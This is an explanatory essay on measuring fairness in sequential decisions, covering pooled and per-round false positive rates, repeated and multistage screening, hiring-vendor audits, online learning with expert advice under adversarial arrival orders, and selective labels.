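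Requiring fairness at every step can hurt the performance of a system that is still learning. *Fairness in Learning-Based Sequential Decision Algorithms* (Zhang and Liu, 2021) reviews a result about a decision-maker that repeatedly picks one of K candidates and must never favour a worse one over a better one. Until it can tell two candidates apart, it must treat them alike. On some problems, it therefore keeps losing at a constant rate for on the order of K³ steps.

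### Equal in each period, unequal in total

Suppose the false positive rate is 10% for both group A and group B in period one, and 30% for both in period two. The agency judges 1,000 innocent people from each group, each person once, but it judges most of those from A in period one and most of those from B in period two.

| | Wrongly flagged in period one | Wrongly flagged in period two | Pooled rate |
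|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 800 | 60 of 200 | 14% |
| B | 20 of 200 | 240 of 800 | 26% |

The 12-point gap is the 20-point change in the rate multiplied by the difference in the share of each group that the agency judged in period two (80% minus 20%). The gap disappears if the rate stays constant or if both groups arrive at the same times. Pooling can even reverse a comparison, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. If A's rates were 12% and 32%, innocent people in A would fare worse than those in B in both periods, yet A's pooled rate would be 16%, ten points below B's.

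Whether B has a complaint depends on why the rate rose. If a new law lowered the cut-off for everybody, B was unlucky in its timing. If officials lowered the cut-off because they knew B's cases were coming, they discriminated, and a per-round comparison would not show it.

Pooling can also hide unequal treatment. If A's rate is 10% in the first period and 30% in the second, B's rates are the reverse, and the agency judges equal numbers in each period, both pooled rates are 20%. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this kind of masking across jobs instead of periods. They studied 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all of which used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games.

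Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from white people. That gap is too small to suggest discrimination under the American four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the rule for Black applicants, and 26% of Black people's applications went to those positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the average looks fair. The researchers could not measure who was suited to the jobs, so these figures aren't false positive rates, but differences in false positive rates can cancel out across positions in the same way.

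### The chance of at least one wrongful flag

Per-round and pooled false positive rates can both be equal across groups while innocent people in one group are more likely to be wrongly flagged at least once, because they are checked more often. Suppose every check wrongly flags 2% of innocent people in either group, but people in A go through five checks a year and people in B go through 20, perhaps because B's neighbourhood has a police face-recognition camera. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful flag in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% in A and 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33.2% in B. The agency could lower B's chance to 9.6% by cutting B's false positive rate to about 0.5% per check, but then neither the per-round nor the pooled rates would be equal.

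Errors are rarely independent in practice. If a camera wrongly matches a woman to a suspect because the two look alike, it will probably do so again tomorrow. The next table keeps the average error rate at 2% per check and changes only how the errors are distributed across people.

| Who suffers the errors | At least one wrongful flag (A, B) | Wrongful flags per affected person (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
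| Anyone, independently at each check | 9.6%, 33.2% | 1.0, 1.2 |
| One person in ten, with a 20% chance at each check | 6.7%, 9.9% | 1.5, 4.0 |
| The same 2% of people every time | 2%, 2% | 5, 20 |

As errors become more correlated, the gap between the groups narrows in how many people are wrongly flagged but widens in how often those people are wrongly flagged. Innocent people receive an average of 0.1 wrongful flags in A and 0.4 in B in every row. In the last row, the groups meet the per-person reading of equality, even though the police would stop a suspect's lookalike 20 times a year in B and five times in A.

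Two groups with the same average rate on each check and the same number of checks can still differ in the share of people who get a given result at least once. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, describe two groups whose average chance of success on one application is 75%. Everyone in the first group has a 75% chance, while half of the second group have a 50% chance and half have a 100% chance. After two independent applications, 93.75% of the first group and 87.5% of the second have succeeded at least once.

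Dwork and Ilvento call this a technicality because repetition brings individuals' chances closer together. That is true of chances above one half, but wrongful flags are usually much rarer. If two people have a 2% and a 4% chance of a wrongful flag per check, their chances of at least one over two checks are 4.0% and 7.8%, so the gap nearly doubles. Dwork and Ilvento's guarantee that adding another fair decision keeps the whole fair assumes that everyone has at least an even chance.

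### Rejection by every employer

A job applicant who is wrongly rejected by one employer can still be hired by another. The worst outcome is rejection by every employer, which is more likely when employers' errors are correlated. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants in both group A and group B, but their errors are independent for A and identical for B. Among qualified applicants who apply to all three, 0.8% of group A and 20% of group B would be rejected by every employer.

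| Qualified applicants rejected by | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| at least one employer | 48.8% | 20% |
| all three employers | 0.8% | 20% |

A does worse on the first measure and B does much worse on the second, although every employer has equal false positive rates. Anyone setting a per-person requirement therefore has to specify whether a single error causes the harm or only an unbroken run of errors does.

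The pymetrics data show such runs. The company keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and applies each job's model to them, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If every application had independently faced the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation.

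However, when Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 of them. They also simulated applicants applying for more jobs than they really had, but only jobs that similar applicants had applied for. The simulated applicants needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions were independent.

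It is less clear how much of this the shared vendor causes. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment in which other researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and rejections in that experiment did look independent. But the experimenters had designed those applications to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Independent employers who judged well would also keep rejecting the same unsuitable people. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the people every model rejected would have done the jobs well.

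### Chains of decisions

In a chain, only people flagged at one stage go on to the next. If a screening program flags 20% of innocent people, and investigators then flag half of those, the final false positive rate is 10%. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Kitchen and colleagues, 2017) shows how rates multiply in this way in hiring, where passing a stage is a benefit, and the same arithmetic works for flags. *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues, 2019) calls equality at every stage local fairness and equality at the end global fairness, and proves that local fairness implies global fairness.

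The proof measures every stage against the same final trait, which organisations often fail to do. In an invented example, a benefits office uses a program to find irregular records and investigators to find fraud. The program flags 80% of irregular records and 5% of regular ones in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds for irregular records. But 40% of innocent people in B have irregular records, perhaps because they change jobs often, compared with 10% in A. The program therefore flags 35% of innocent people in B and 12.5% in A. If the investigators wrongly accuse one in ten of the innocent people they see in each group, the final false positive rates are 3.5% in B and 1.25% in A. Bower and colleagues give a similar case in which good candidates never reach an interview because nobody taught them to write a CV.

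An auditor also has to test each stage on the people who reach it. Suppose two stages, tested separately, each flag 20% of all innocent people in both group A and group B. If the stages' errors are independent in A and identical in B, the whole chain wrongly flags 4% of innocent people in A and 20% in B.

Later decisions may also depend on who else got through, as Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) show in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*. Their example is a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. The company could hire equally good people from both groups at the same rate, but never promote those from one group because it placed them alongside stronger colleagues. They prove that this kind of unfairness can be arbitrarily large with only two stages, and that simple audits fail to detect it.

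Conversely, unequal stages can produce equal error rates at the end. Blum, Stangl and Vakilian (2022), in *Multi Stage Screening*, describe two tests. The first passes three-quarters of group A's qualified candidates and none of its unqualified ones, but passes each candidate from group B with probability one half, qualified or not. The second test does the same with the groups reversed. If an employer applies only the first test to A and only the second to B, each stage rejects qualified candidates from only one group, but overall the employer wrongly rejects a quarter of the qualified candidates in each.

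If the employer also had to equalise the rates at each stage, it could match the losses by rejecting a random quarter of the other group each time. It would still end up with only qualified people, but it would wrongly reject 44% of qualified candidates instead of 25%. This fits a theorem of Blum and colleagues, who prove that stage-by-stage equality need not reduce precision if the employer cares only about precision, but that this result fails if the employer also cares how many qualified candidates it loses.

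Fixed limits on how many people may pass each stage can make local fairness reduce precision too. On three standard datasets, Emelianov and colleagues found that the best globally fair selection was up to 1.6 times as precise as the best locally fair one. (They describe this as a 60% reduction in precision, but it is a reduction of 37.5%.)

Employers can also equalise two groups' final error rates by giving extra tests to the group whose results are noisier, as Cohen, Lipton and Mansour (2020) show in *Efficient Candidate Screening Under Multiple Tests and Implications for Fairness*. Members of that group then go through more tests to get the same treatment, which matters if a test is a day of interviews or a home visit.

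A later stage can also undo an earlier correction. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, used data on nearly 800,000 applicants to eight technology firms to simulate shortlists with equal numbers of men and women. The constraint often did little to increase the number of women hired. If the screening algorithm and the manager value the same things, the women added to the shortlist tend to be the ones the manager ranks lowest, so the manager rejects them even without any bias against women.

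### When places are limited

Equal error rates mean less when people compete for a fixed number of places. If 100 qualified people apply for three jobs, the employer must reject at least 97, however well it judges them. Khalili, Zhang and Abroshan use this example in *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models* (2021), with 90 applicants in group A and ten in group B. If rejecting a qualified person counts as a false positive, equal false positive rates give each qualified applicant a 3% chance of a job. A random draw with these odds would give all three jobs to group A about 73% of the time.

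A tolerance in percentage points also stops working when nearly everyone is rejected. Khalili and colleagues used real credit scores to simulate a decision-maker filling one place by considering applicants one at a time until accepting someone. The applicants were 88% white and 12% Black. With a tolerance of one point, the most accurate rule accepted only applicants with nearly perfect scores. It gave the place to a qualified white applicant 99% of the time and to a qualified Black applicant practically never. The rule satisfied the constraint because it rejected almost every qualified applicant it considered in either group, and rejection rates of 99.5% and 100% are only half a point apart.

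Khalili and colleagues then required at least a 50% chance of filling the place within 100 applicants, and tightened the tolerance to a tenth of a point. The place now went to a qualified white applicant 93.1% of the time and to a qualified Black applicant 5.8% of the time. The gap mostly reflects how few of the qualified applicants were Black.

They propose a different criterion, equal selection, under which the place is equally likely to go to a qualified member of each group. In the credit data, this reduced the chance of choosing a qualified person only from about 99% to 97%. But it equalizes the groups' representation, not the risk to individuals. In the example with three jobs, each qualified person in B would have a 15% chance of a job, compared with 1.7% for each qualified person in A, so the criterion conflicts directly with equal false positive rates.

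Order of arrival matters too. Suppose an employer with one job accepts each qualified applicant it considers with 50% probability, and two people from A arrive before two from B. Their chances of getting the job are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%. The rule is the same for everyone it reaches, but A's average chance is four times B's. Dwork and Ilvento note that people with friends at a company tend to hear about jobs first. An employer with a complete list of applicants can solve the problem by shuffling it. Dwork and Ilvento prove that no procedure can guarantee fairness if applicants arrive in the worst possible order and their number is unknown.

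### Deadlines and running totals

A pooled target has to cover some period, and a system can meet it in ways that nobody intended. Suppose an agency must equalise its pooled false positive rates by the end of December. By September it has wrongly flagged 30 of 300 innocent people in group A and 60 of 300 in group B, and it expects to judge another 100 innocent people from each group. If it wrongly flags 35 of the next 100 in A and five of the next 100 in B, both groups finish at 16.25%. Innocent people in A who arrive in autumn face seven times the risk of those in B, to offset earlier errors that harmed other people, who are no better off as a result.

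Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, develops "fairness shields", programs that monitor another system's decisions and override some of them to keep a measure of group fairness within a set limit over a fixed period. The shields interfere as little as possible while still guaranteeing this limit. Cano Córdoba gives a counterexample showing that reusing a one-year shield every year doesn't guarantee fairness over several years. The two-period example shows why, since its rates were equal in each period but 12 points apart in total.

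The system may drift after the deadline. If the agency continues the running total instead of starting again, the older decisions dilute any new gap. For example, after 1,000 innocent people per group with no gap, a ten-point gap could last for another 250 innocent people per group before the pooled gap exceeded two points. A rolling window of recent decisions would show a new gap sooner, but it contains fewer cases, so chance alone would produce larger gaps.

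Over an unlimited period, a guarantee about the average barely limits the gap in early cases. If two groups' false positive rates differ by 30 percentage points for the first 1,000 innocent people in each group and are equal afterwards, the pooled gap is only 0.3 points after 100,000 innocent people in each group. A learning system that aims for low regret cannot always achieve even pooled equality if cases arrive in an unfavourable order.

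### Which reading fits which harm

Pretrial detention calls for the per-round reading. Each wrongful detention is a serious harm, and leniency towards someone else next month does not repair it. If a court balanced its yearly totals by detaining more innocent people from the other group, it would only increase the number of people harmed.

The harm from police stops accumulates, so the relevant measure is the number of wrongful stops an innocent person should expect in a year, which is the false positive rate multiplied by the number of checks. The chance of at least one error is a better measure when the first error does most of the damage, as with a wrongful arrest that stays on a person's record. For jobs, loans and housing, where one acceptance may be enough, the chance of being rejected everywhere matters most. If a group does worse on these measures because it faces more checks, it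 is usually better to equalize the number of checks than to compensate with different false positive rates. Cutting group B's rate to 0.5% while group A's stays at 2% would make an innocent person in A four times as likely to be flagged as one in B at the same check.

The false positive rate pooled across periods doesn't measure any particular person's risk unless everyone faces the same rule equally often. It is more useful for judging an institution's record, because it can reveal changes in the rule that coincide with one group's arrival. An auditor should look at it alongside the rates for each period, since each measure can miss differences between groups that the other reveals.

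Equal false positive rates at the end of a chain of decisions are enough if the earlier stages impose little burden, as when a program reads a CV. In a criminal investigation, however, a search or a night in custody does harm even if prosecutors later drop the case, so each of those stages needs its own comparison. The denominator for each group is everyone in it who was innocent at the start.

An institution can apply these readings only if it has the records. Calculating the risk per person requires linking decisions about the same individual, often across organisations that share no data. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of the public employment agency Barcelona Activa, divides the agency's hiring process into seven stages. Employers make the final choice and don't tell the agency whom they hired, so it can compare groups on its own shortlists but not among the people hired.

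## Learning when cases arrive in an unfavourable order

A system that learns from its results keeps changing its rule, so its false positive rate may be much higher in its first thousand decisions than in its last thousand. If one group's innocent members mostly arrive while the rate is high, the pooled rates will differ between groups, as in the two-period example in the previous section. Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018) proved in *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice* that a learning system sometimes can't avoid this, even if every rule it chooses from has equal false positive rates across groups.

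### Learning from expert advice

Their model is a standard one called prediction with expert advice. The "experts" are fixed rules, which may be computer models, checklists or people. Cases arrive one at a time, and in each round the learner (the algorithm that combines the rules) does the following:

1. It gives each rule a probability, based on how well the rule has done so far.
2. It picks a rule at random with those probabilities and makes the decision that the rule recommends.
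3. It finds out whether the person was a true case, and so which rules were wrong.
4. It lowers the probability of the rules that were wrong.

The best-known version is multiplicative weights. Every rule starts with a weight of 1, and the learner multiplies that weight by 1 − η each time the rule is wrong, where η is the learning rate. The learner picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight. With two rules and a learning rate of 0.1, a rule that has made ten more mistakes than the other has 35% of the other's weight, so the learner follows it 26% of the time. If it has made 50 more mistakes than the other, the learner follows it 0.5% of the time.

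The regret of multiplicative weights is its expected number of extra errors compared with the best single rule. With d rules and T rounds, regret grows no faster than √(T log d), so the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero as T grows. This holds for every sequence of cases, even one chosen by an opponent, called the adversary, who knows the algorithm. The guarantee is useful in fields such as lending, where the economy can change how borrowers behave.

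Blum and colleagues assume that every rule is fair, to isolate the effect of the order in which cases arrive. If cases came at random from a stable population, fairness would be easy, because the learner would soon identify the best rule, stick to it and have its equal error rates. Blum and colleagues require the groups' rates to match only over the long run, whereas Bechavod and colleagues limit the gap in every round.

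### Two fair rules, one unfair combination

The first theorem concerns learners that ignore group membership, as the law may require in hiring. Blum and colleagues proved it for false negatives. The version given here swaps true cases with non-cases, and flags with non-flags, so that the proof applies to false positives.

Groups A and B are the same size, and members of both arrive at random throughout. One rule flags everybody, so its false positive rate is 100% in both groups. The other, more careful rule is wrong slightly more than 25% of the time, whatever the person's group and whether or not they are a true case. Half the members of each group are true cases. In A, true cases and non-cases arrive evenly mixed, but in B all the true cases arrive in the first half of the sequence and all the non-cases in the second. With 4,000 people, the numbers are as follows:

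| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals from A | 500 true cases, 500 non-cases | 500 true cases, 500 non-cases |
| Arrivals from B | 1,000 true cases | 1,000 non-cases |
| Errors from flagging everybody | 500 | 1,500 |
| Errors from the careful rule | just over 500 | just over 500 |

In the first half, flagging everybody is slightly better, and a learner with vanishing regret must do so almost all the time. If it often used the careful rule instead, the adversary could make everyone in the second half a true case. Flagging everybody would then cause no further errors, and the learner could never make up for its extra errors in the first half. If the adversary keeps to its original plan, flagging everybody in the second half is wrong three times out of four, so the learner must switch to the careful rule quickly.

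B's non-cases all arrive in the second half, so the learner wrongly flags about 25% of them. Half of A's non-cases arrive in the first half, when the learner flags everybody, and the rest arrive in the second. A's false positive rate is therefore the average of 100% and 25%, or about 62.5%, which is about 37.5 percentage points higher than B's.

The gap gets as close to 3/8 as one likes if the careful rule's error rate is close enough to 25% and the sequence is long enough. Large gaps can also appear in shorter sequences. Suppose 10,000 people arrive in the same pattern, the careful rule is wrong 30% of the time, and the learner uses multiplicative weights with a standard learning rate for that length (0.0083). The learner makes about 83 more errors than the careful rule would alone, a difference of less than 1% of all decisions. Yet it wrongly flags about 59% of A's non-cases and 38% of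 B's.

### Why knowing the group may not help

Blum and colleagues prove that a learner can fail even if it knows everyone's group and tries to compensate for earlier errors. In their second theorem, again restated for false positives, group A makes up a share b of arrivals, where b is less than 49%. One rule flags everybody and the other flags nobody. The adversary now chooses each outcome in response to the learner's probabilities.

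For roughly the first 1% of rounds, everyone from B is a true case. People from A are also true cases, unless the learner is at least 99% likely to flag them, in which case they are innocent. If the learner always stayed below 99%, everyone would be a true case, and it would miss more than 1% of A's members while the rule that flags everybody would miss none. So the learner has to reach 99% for A at some point, and A's innocent members arrive only when it does. A's false positive rate is therefore about 99%.

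In the remaining rounds, everyone from A is a true case and everyone from B is innocent. The rule that flags nobody is now wrong only about A, which is less than half the time. To keep its regret low, the learner can't wrongly flag too many people in B. The adversary can therefore force a gap in false positive rates of almost

(0.49 − 0.99b) / (1 − b).

If A makes up a quarter of arrivals, the formula gives a gap of 32 percentage points. But the formula assumes that flagging nobody is wrong in about half of all rounds, however small A is. Here it is wrong in only about 26% of rounds, so the same argument proves a gap of at least 64 points. Separate weights for each group would widen the gap further, because the learner would soon stop flagging people in B, and their false positive rate would fall to about 1%.

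The groups in this sequence differ in size and in their share of true cases, which is about 99% in A and about 1% in B. Blum and colleagues note that their result cannot extend to groups of equal size in which half the members are true cases. They leave open how balanced the groups must be before a learner that sees group membership can keep the rates equal, and no later work appears to have settled this.

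Demographic parity is easier to preserve than equal false positive rates. *Fairness with Exponential Weights* (Pasteris, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) gives an algorithm that satisfies parity exactly in every round, even when an adversary chooses the whole sequence. Parity depends only on how often a rule flags each group, which the algorithm can compute in advance if given the make-up of the groups. The false positive rate also depends on who is innocent, which the learner observes only after deciding.

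### Equalising all errors together

Blum and colleagues also consider a different requirement, which they call equalised error rates. The learner must be wrong equally often about each group, counting wrongful flags and missed true cases together. They suggest it for uses such as speech recognition, where all mistakes are about equally bad. If every rule meets this requirement, a learner can meet it too by running multiplicative weights separately for each group. The proof shows that, within each group,

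(1 − 4η) × E ≤ learner's errors ≤ (1 + η) × E + (ln d)/η,

where E is the number of errors that the best rule for that group would have made. The upper limit is the usual guarantee of low regret. The lower limit means that multiplicative weights can't do much better than the best fixed rule either. Since the best rule has the same error rate in both groups, the learner's error rates must also be close. To guarantee a gap of at most five percentage points with two rules, the proof needs about 10,000 people from each group.

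A single set of weights for everybody can fail badly. Suppose the groups arrive in four blocks of equal length, and in each block one rule is always right and the other always wrong:

| Block | Group | Rule that is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | first |
| 2 | B | second |
| 3 | A | second |
| 4 | B | first |

Each rule misclassifies half the members of each group. At the start of each of A's blocks, the two rules have equal records, so the learner soon finds the right one. Members of B always arrive just after the right rule has changed, when the weights still favour the wrong one. The learner therefore misclassifies almost no one in A and nearly everyone in B.

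The lower limit on errors is necessary too. Some algorithms adapt to change by competing with the best sequence of rules that switches only occasionally, and engineers often prefer them for this reason. Suppose an agency runs one for each group. For every member of A, the adversary ensures that the rule the learner currently favours is wrong, so the learner errs at least half the time. For B, the second rule is always right at first, and the first rule is always right later. The adversary chooses the lengths of these two periods so that each rule makes as many errors about B as about A. The adaptive learner switches soon after the change and makes few errors about B, so the two groups' error rates differ by almost 50 percentage points. Multiplicative weights would keep following the second rule long after the change, because that rule's overall record would still be better. B's error rate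 would then also rise to about half, so the rates would be equal only because of avoidable errors about B, which would not help A.

Other work extends the positive result. *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning* (2021) shows that more algorithms have a suitable lower limit on their errors, including a version of multiplicative weights whose learning rate falls over time. The guarantee can also hold at every point in the sequence, not just at the end. *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability* (Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz, 2021) considers people who arrive at random, with an adversary choosing only their outcomes. It also finds that low regret and equal average error rates are compatible if the learner sees group membership. If the learner doesn't see it, the adversary can prevent this unless the two groups' other features are distributed almost identically.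 For a tolerance of five points, the two distributions would have to overlap by about 89%.

But equal error rates do not guarantee equal false positive rates. In a long version of the first theorem's sequence, separate learners would be wrong about a quarter of each group. For A, the careful rule is better from the start, so the false positive rate is 25%. For B, flagging everybody makes no errors in the first half, and by then it has made so many fewer errors than the careful rule that the learner keeps doing it for a third of the second half. The learner wrongly flags half of B's non-cases and misses none of B's true cases. Blum and colleagues give a starker example, in which a racist admissions officer accepts everyone from one ethnic group and rejects everyone from another. If half of each group is qualified, the officer's error rate is 50% for both.

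Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, drop the equality requirement for settings where people mainly want accurate decisions, such as medical treatment. They object that equalising can mean deliberately treating the majority worse because the data on a minority are poor. Their learner is designed to do nearly as well for each group as the best rule available for that group, even when groups overlap, as women and Hispanic people do.

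This is possible if every error counts the same, but may be impossible if each group's result is the average of its false positive and false negative rates. One wrongful flag raises the false positive rate a lot in a group with few non-cases, and one miss raises the false negative rate a lot in a group with few true cases. If someone belongs to both groups, leaving them unflagged may be better for the first group's result and flagging them may be better for the second's. This conflict exists whatever order people arrive in.

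### Cases from a stable population

Sun, Ramirez and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Reducing Biases in Combining Multiple Experts Online*, remove the adversary and assume that people arrive at random from a stable population. They aim for approximate equalised odds and allow the rules themselves to be somewhat unfair.

Their algorithm, G-FORCE, keeps separate weights for true cases and non-cases in each group, which makes four sets. When a person arrives, their group is known but whether they are a true case is not, so the algorithm chooses at random between that group's two sets. Once the outcome is known, it updates only the set that matches. It also keeps adjusting the odds of choosing each set to balance equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and low regret.

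The guarantee is loose. At the learning rate used in the experiments (0.35), even if the odds can be set perfectly, the gap in false positive rates may be as large as 0.68 times the best rule's false positive rate plus 1.35 times the largest gap in any single rule. If none of the rules had a gap and the best one wrongly flagged 20% of non-cases, the limit would still be about 14 percentage points. A lower learning rate tightens the limit but slows learning.

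Sun and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated data with four rules. Each rule was perfect for one of four sets of people (true cases in A, for example) and no better than a coin toss for the other three. A made up 90% of arrivals, and the base rate was 70% in A and 30% in B.

| Learner | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights for everybody | 2 points | 49 points |
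| One set for each group | 49 points | 49 points |
| G-FORCE | 18 points | 19 points |

Using one set of weights for everybody came closest to equal false positive rates, but only because both groups' rates were about 50%. True cases in A were the largest set of people, so the best single rule was the one that made no errors on them, and that rule classifies every non-case by coin toss. G-FORCE's advantage over separate weights for each group depended on the difference in base rates. When B's base rate was 60%, separate weights produced slightly smaller gaps than G-FORCE.

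The improvement on real data was smaller. On the COMPAS records, the gap in false positive rates was 18 points with G-FORCE and 20 with separate weights for each group, and results varied by three or four points between runs. The five available rules each had a gap of between 15 and 24 points, so the algorithm had no fair rule to choose. On census data, G-FORCE reduced the gap in the share of high earners it missed from 17 points to 8. Average regret rose by no more than about one error per 100 decisions.

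### How realistic the unfavourable order is

Sun and colleagues call a stable population more realistic than an adversary, but warn that applicants react to decisions, which changes who applies. Blum and colleagues argue that populations are often unstable, since a recession or a bank's own earlier loans can affect who repays. One of the NIPS referees (2018), who reviewed their paper for the machine-learning conference, complained that it had no real-world example that fitted the model. Another suggested a weaker adversary, with outcomes drawn from a distribution.

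The first theorem comes close to meeting that request. Its adversary can fix the plan in advance, and within each half people arrive at random from a stable population. What makes the sequence unrealistic is the size of the change in B, from all true cases to none. Smaller changes produce smaller gaps:

| B's base rate (first half, second half) | Careful rule's error rate | FPR in A | FPR in B | Gap |
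|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0% | 25% | 62.5% | 25% | 37.5 points |
| 80%, 20% | 35% | 67.5% | 48% | 19.5 points |
| 60%, 40% | 45% | 72.5% | 67% | 5.5 points |

A's base rate is 50% throughout. In each row, the careful rule is slightly worse during the first half than flagging everybody, so the learner has to start by flagging everybody and end with the careful rule.

The gap also depends on how much the rules differ. Suppose each rule has a false positive rate that stays the same over time and is equal in both groups. If the lowest of these rates is 10% and the highest is 15%, the learner's rate always lies between them, so no order of arrival can create an expected gap of more than five points. An agency can therefore limit the gap by leaving out rules whose false positive rates are far from the others, such as one that flags everybody, though it may lose accuracy if the best rule is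 among them.

The second theorem is harder to apply to real agencies. Fraudsters may probe a detection system and adjust to it, but they can't arrange for innocent members of one group to turn up only when the system is almost certain to flag them. The theorem also relies on groups with almost opposite base rates. It rules out a guarantee that holds for every sequence, but it doesn't show that large gaps are likely.

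Both the adversarial model and the stable one make the learner's task too easy in one respect, because they assume that it learns the truth about each person before the next one arrives. Sun and colleagues leave delays to future work, giving the example of a bank that has to wait to see whether a borrower defaults. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have defaulted.

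## Learning when outcomes are seen after only one of the two decisions

With selective labels, the part of the false positive rate that can't be observed depends on what a flag leads to. A tax office investigates the people it flags and learns the truth only about them, so it can count its false positives but not its true negatives. A court detains the defendants it flags and learns the truth only about those it releases, so its false positives are the missing part.

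In the first section's example, the system wrongly flagged 120 of A's 600 non-cases and 160 of B's 800, a rate of 20% in both groups. An agency running that system would see only part of this:

| | A flag means investigation | A flag means detention |
|---|---|---|
| Whose outcomes the agency sees | people it flagged | people it did not flag |
| Non-cases it can count (A, B) | 120, 160 | 480, 640 |
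| Non-cases it cannot count (A, B) | 480, 640 | 120, 160 |
| False positive rate among the people it observes (A, B) | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |

The last row is meaningless because the tax office and the court would each find equal rates across groups however they treated those groups. The tax office has investigated every taxpayer it has confirmed to be honest, and the court has detained none of the defendants it knows to be harmless.

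Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove this for the share of creditworthy applicants whom a lender approves. Among approved applicants that share is always 100%, so the gap between groups is always zero. They call this measure equality of opportunity and do not apply the result to false positive rates. But if a flag means refusal, the false positive rate is 100% minus the same share, so the result also holds for false positive rates.

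The tax office can calculate its precision, which is 71% in A and 48% in B. The court can calculate the share of people it released who went on to offend, which is 17% in A and 7% in B. Neither agency can tell from these figures that the false positive rates are equal. Without further assumptions, the court's false positive rate could be anywhere from 0% to 47% in A and from 0% to 33% in B, because any number of the people it detained could have been harmless. The tax office's could be anywhere from 17% to 100% in A and from 19% to 100% in B.

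Liu and colleagues show that replacing such ranges with a single estimate requires two conditions. First, outcomes must be missing at random given the recorded facts, which means that detained defendants, if released, would have behaved like released defendants with the same records. This assumption fails if a judge reacts to something in the courtroom that nobody records. Second, defendants with every combination of recorded facts must have had some chance of release. A court that applies a strict cut-off violates this condition because it never releases anyone above the cut-off.

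Liu and colleagues can sometimes avoid these assumptions. If the data show that an algorithm is inefficient whatever the missing outcomes are, they can construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. However, they measure fairness in this result by demographic parity, which an agency can calculate without knowing any outcomes.

### Predicting the missing outcomes

An agency can use predictions to estimate the outcomes it doesn't observe. A court could train a model on the defendants it released, use it to estimate how many of the detained defendants were harmless, and add that number to the count of released defendants who proved harmless. Suppose the model estimates that 120 of the 420 people detained in A are harmless, and 160 of the 310 in B. The estimated false positive rate is then 20% in both groups. But if 240 of the people detained in A are really harmless,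 the true rate there is 240 out of 720, or 33%. If the estimate for B is correct, the court would miss a difference of 13 percentage points between the groups.

Valdrighi and colleagues work out how prediction errors distort the comparison. In their simplest case, fairness means that both groups are equally likely to be able to repay a loan, and

observed gap = true gap + (r₁ × e₁ − r₀ × e₀).

Here r is the share of a group that the lender refuses, and e is the average amount by which the model overstates repayment among the people refused. A poor model does little damage if the lender refuses few people. For equality of opportunity, the error multiplies:

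estimated share approved = true share approved × (true number of creditworthy people ÷ estimated number).

In the court example, the true share of harmless people released in A is 67%, and the estimate is 67% × 720/600 = 80%.

This is dangerous for a system that learns under a fairness constraint, because the system can close the observed gap by choosing decisions for which the model's errors cancel the true gap. To keep the true gap within a tolerance, Valdrighi and colleagues require the observed gap and the prediction bias each to be at most half that tolerance. If the tolerance is five points, each can be at most 2.5. The limits are tighter for equality of opportunity.

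The lender cannot measure the bias directly because it concerns people whose outcomes nobody saw. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from everyone the lender has approved at any stage, giving more weight to those who resemble the people it now refuses. This works only if the lender has sometimes approved people of every kind it refuses, so at some point it has to approve applicants it would rather refuse.

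### Approving everyone first

Bechavod and colleagues show how much of this exploration a learner needs if the groups' error rates must be nearly equal in every round. They call the decision that reveals the outcome "positive". This is usually a loan or a release, so they count a mistaken refusal or detention as a false negative. If the flag is an investigation, it reveals the outcome, and their terms match the ones used here. Their results hold for either error rate.

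People arrive one at a time from a stable population, which excludes the hostile sequences that can make equal rates impossible even for a learner that sees every outcome. The learner has a fixed list of rules and knows the total number of decisions, T. It proceeds as follows:

1. It approves roughly the first √T people, whatever their features, and records what they do.
2. It uses these records to estimate the gap in error rates for each mixture of two rules, and discards every mixture whose gap exceeds the tolerance by more than a small margin.
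3. For the remaining decisions, it runs a "bandit" algorithm over the surviving mixtures. (The name comes from slot machines, where a player sees only the payout of the machine they chose.) The algorithm mostly follows the mixtures that have made the fewest errors, but it sometimes tries others and occasionally decides at random, so that it keeps learning.

Approving everyone satisfies the constraint exactly. In the third step, all the remaining mixtures are nearly fair, so the learner can switch between them freely.

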